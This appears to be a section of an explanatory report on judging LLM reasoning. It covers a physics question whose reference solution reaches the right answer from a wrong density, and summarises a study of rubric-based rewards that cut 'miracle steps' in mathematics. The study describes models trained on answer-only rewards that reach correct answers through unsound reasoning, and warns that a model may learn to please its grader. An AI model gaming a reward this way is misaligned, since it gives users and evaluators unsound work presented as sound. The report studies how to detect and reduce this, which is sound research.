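The question is probably missing a square, since it gives A in volt metres, which fits r² but not r. A model that correctly solved the question as printed would not match the reference density. But the total charge is zero for both fields, so the reference solution reaches the right answer to the second part from a density that is wrong for the stated field. This makes it a flawed correct trace, and neither the graph nor a final-answer check on the second part would reveal the error.

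### Rewarding sound reasoning in training

A grader that could recognize unsound derivations would also be useful in training, because a reward based only on the final answer treats a sound derivation and a lucky jump the same. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* tests a rubric-based reward instead. A "miracle step" is a sudden leap to the correct expression after working that does not lead to it. The experiments are all in mathematics, but several of the failures closely resemble errors in physics.

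For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric listing what a sound solution must establish. A rubric could require the solver to check that a quantity is not zero before dividing by it, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. A small model then learned to score complete solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics. For the rolling cylinder, a comparable physics rubric could require the solver to identify the friction force and explain why it does no work.

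The rubric scorer was better than two alternatives at identifying correct answers with unsound reasoning. Its F1 score was 0.693, compared with 0.549 for a model given only a list of common failures and 0.381 for a model that scored individual steps. F1 combines the share of flagged solutions that are flawed with the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags, and a perfect grader scores 1. The step scorer's low score is consistent with the results of Ren and colleagues, whose step checker flagged more than half of the clean solutions. Even with the rubric scorer, 17.6% of the solutions that received a perfect 10 were unsound.

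The researchers then trained two copies of a small model, rewarding one for correct answers and the other according to the rubric scores. The table lists each kind of flaw, the number of solutions with correct answers that contained it, and its nearest counterpart in physics.

| Flaw in mathematics | Nearest flaw in physics | Answer rewards | Rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle step | Recalled or fitted answer | 175 | 50 |
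| Precondition not checked | Law applied without checking its conditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumption | Unjustified approximation | 213 | 167 |
| Error that does not affect the answer | Harmless sign error or false remark | 67 | 118 |

Rubrics worked best against flaws that take the place of an argument. Miracle steps fell by 71%, while unverified assumptions fell by only 22%. Harmless errors became more common, which the paper attributes to longer and more detailed solutions. The overall change is probably good for someone who wants a valid argument, but a count of all false statements, like the one behind the 16% figure, would include the harmless errors and so understate the improvement.

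Rubric training also raised the share of problems on a 2024 mathematics competition for which the model produced at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts, from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores used to train the grader, and judged whether the solutions were sound, so the model may have learned partly to write solutions that Gemini rates highly. This is less worrying because, in checks against human experts, Gemini's judgments agreed well with theirs and did not favor the rubric-trained model. The study could not separate the value of the rubrics from the value of having a strong model supply them.

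Defective answer keys would again be a problem if the method were used in physics. The researchers discarded problems on which Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer. Doing the same in physics would remove many faulty questions, along with some hard ones that Gemini got wrong, but it would keep any question on which Gemini and the reference made the same mistake. If both answers stated that critical damping is always fastest, the rubric could include that claim as a requirement, and training would then reward the error at every step.
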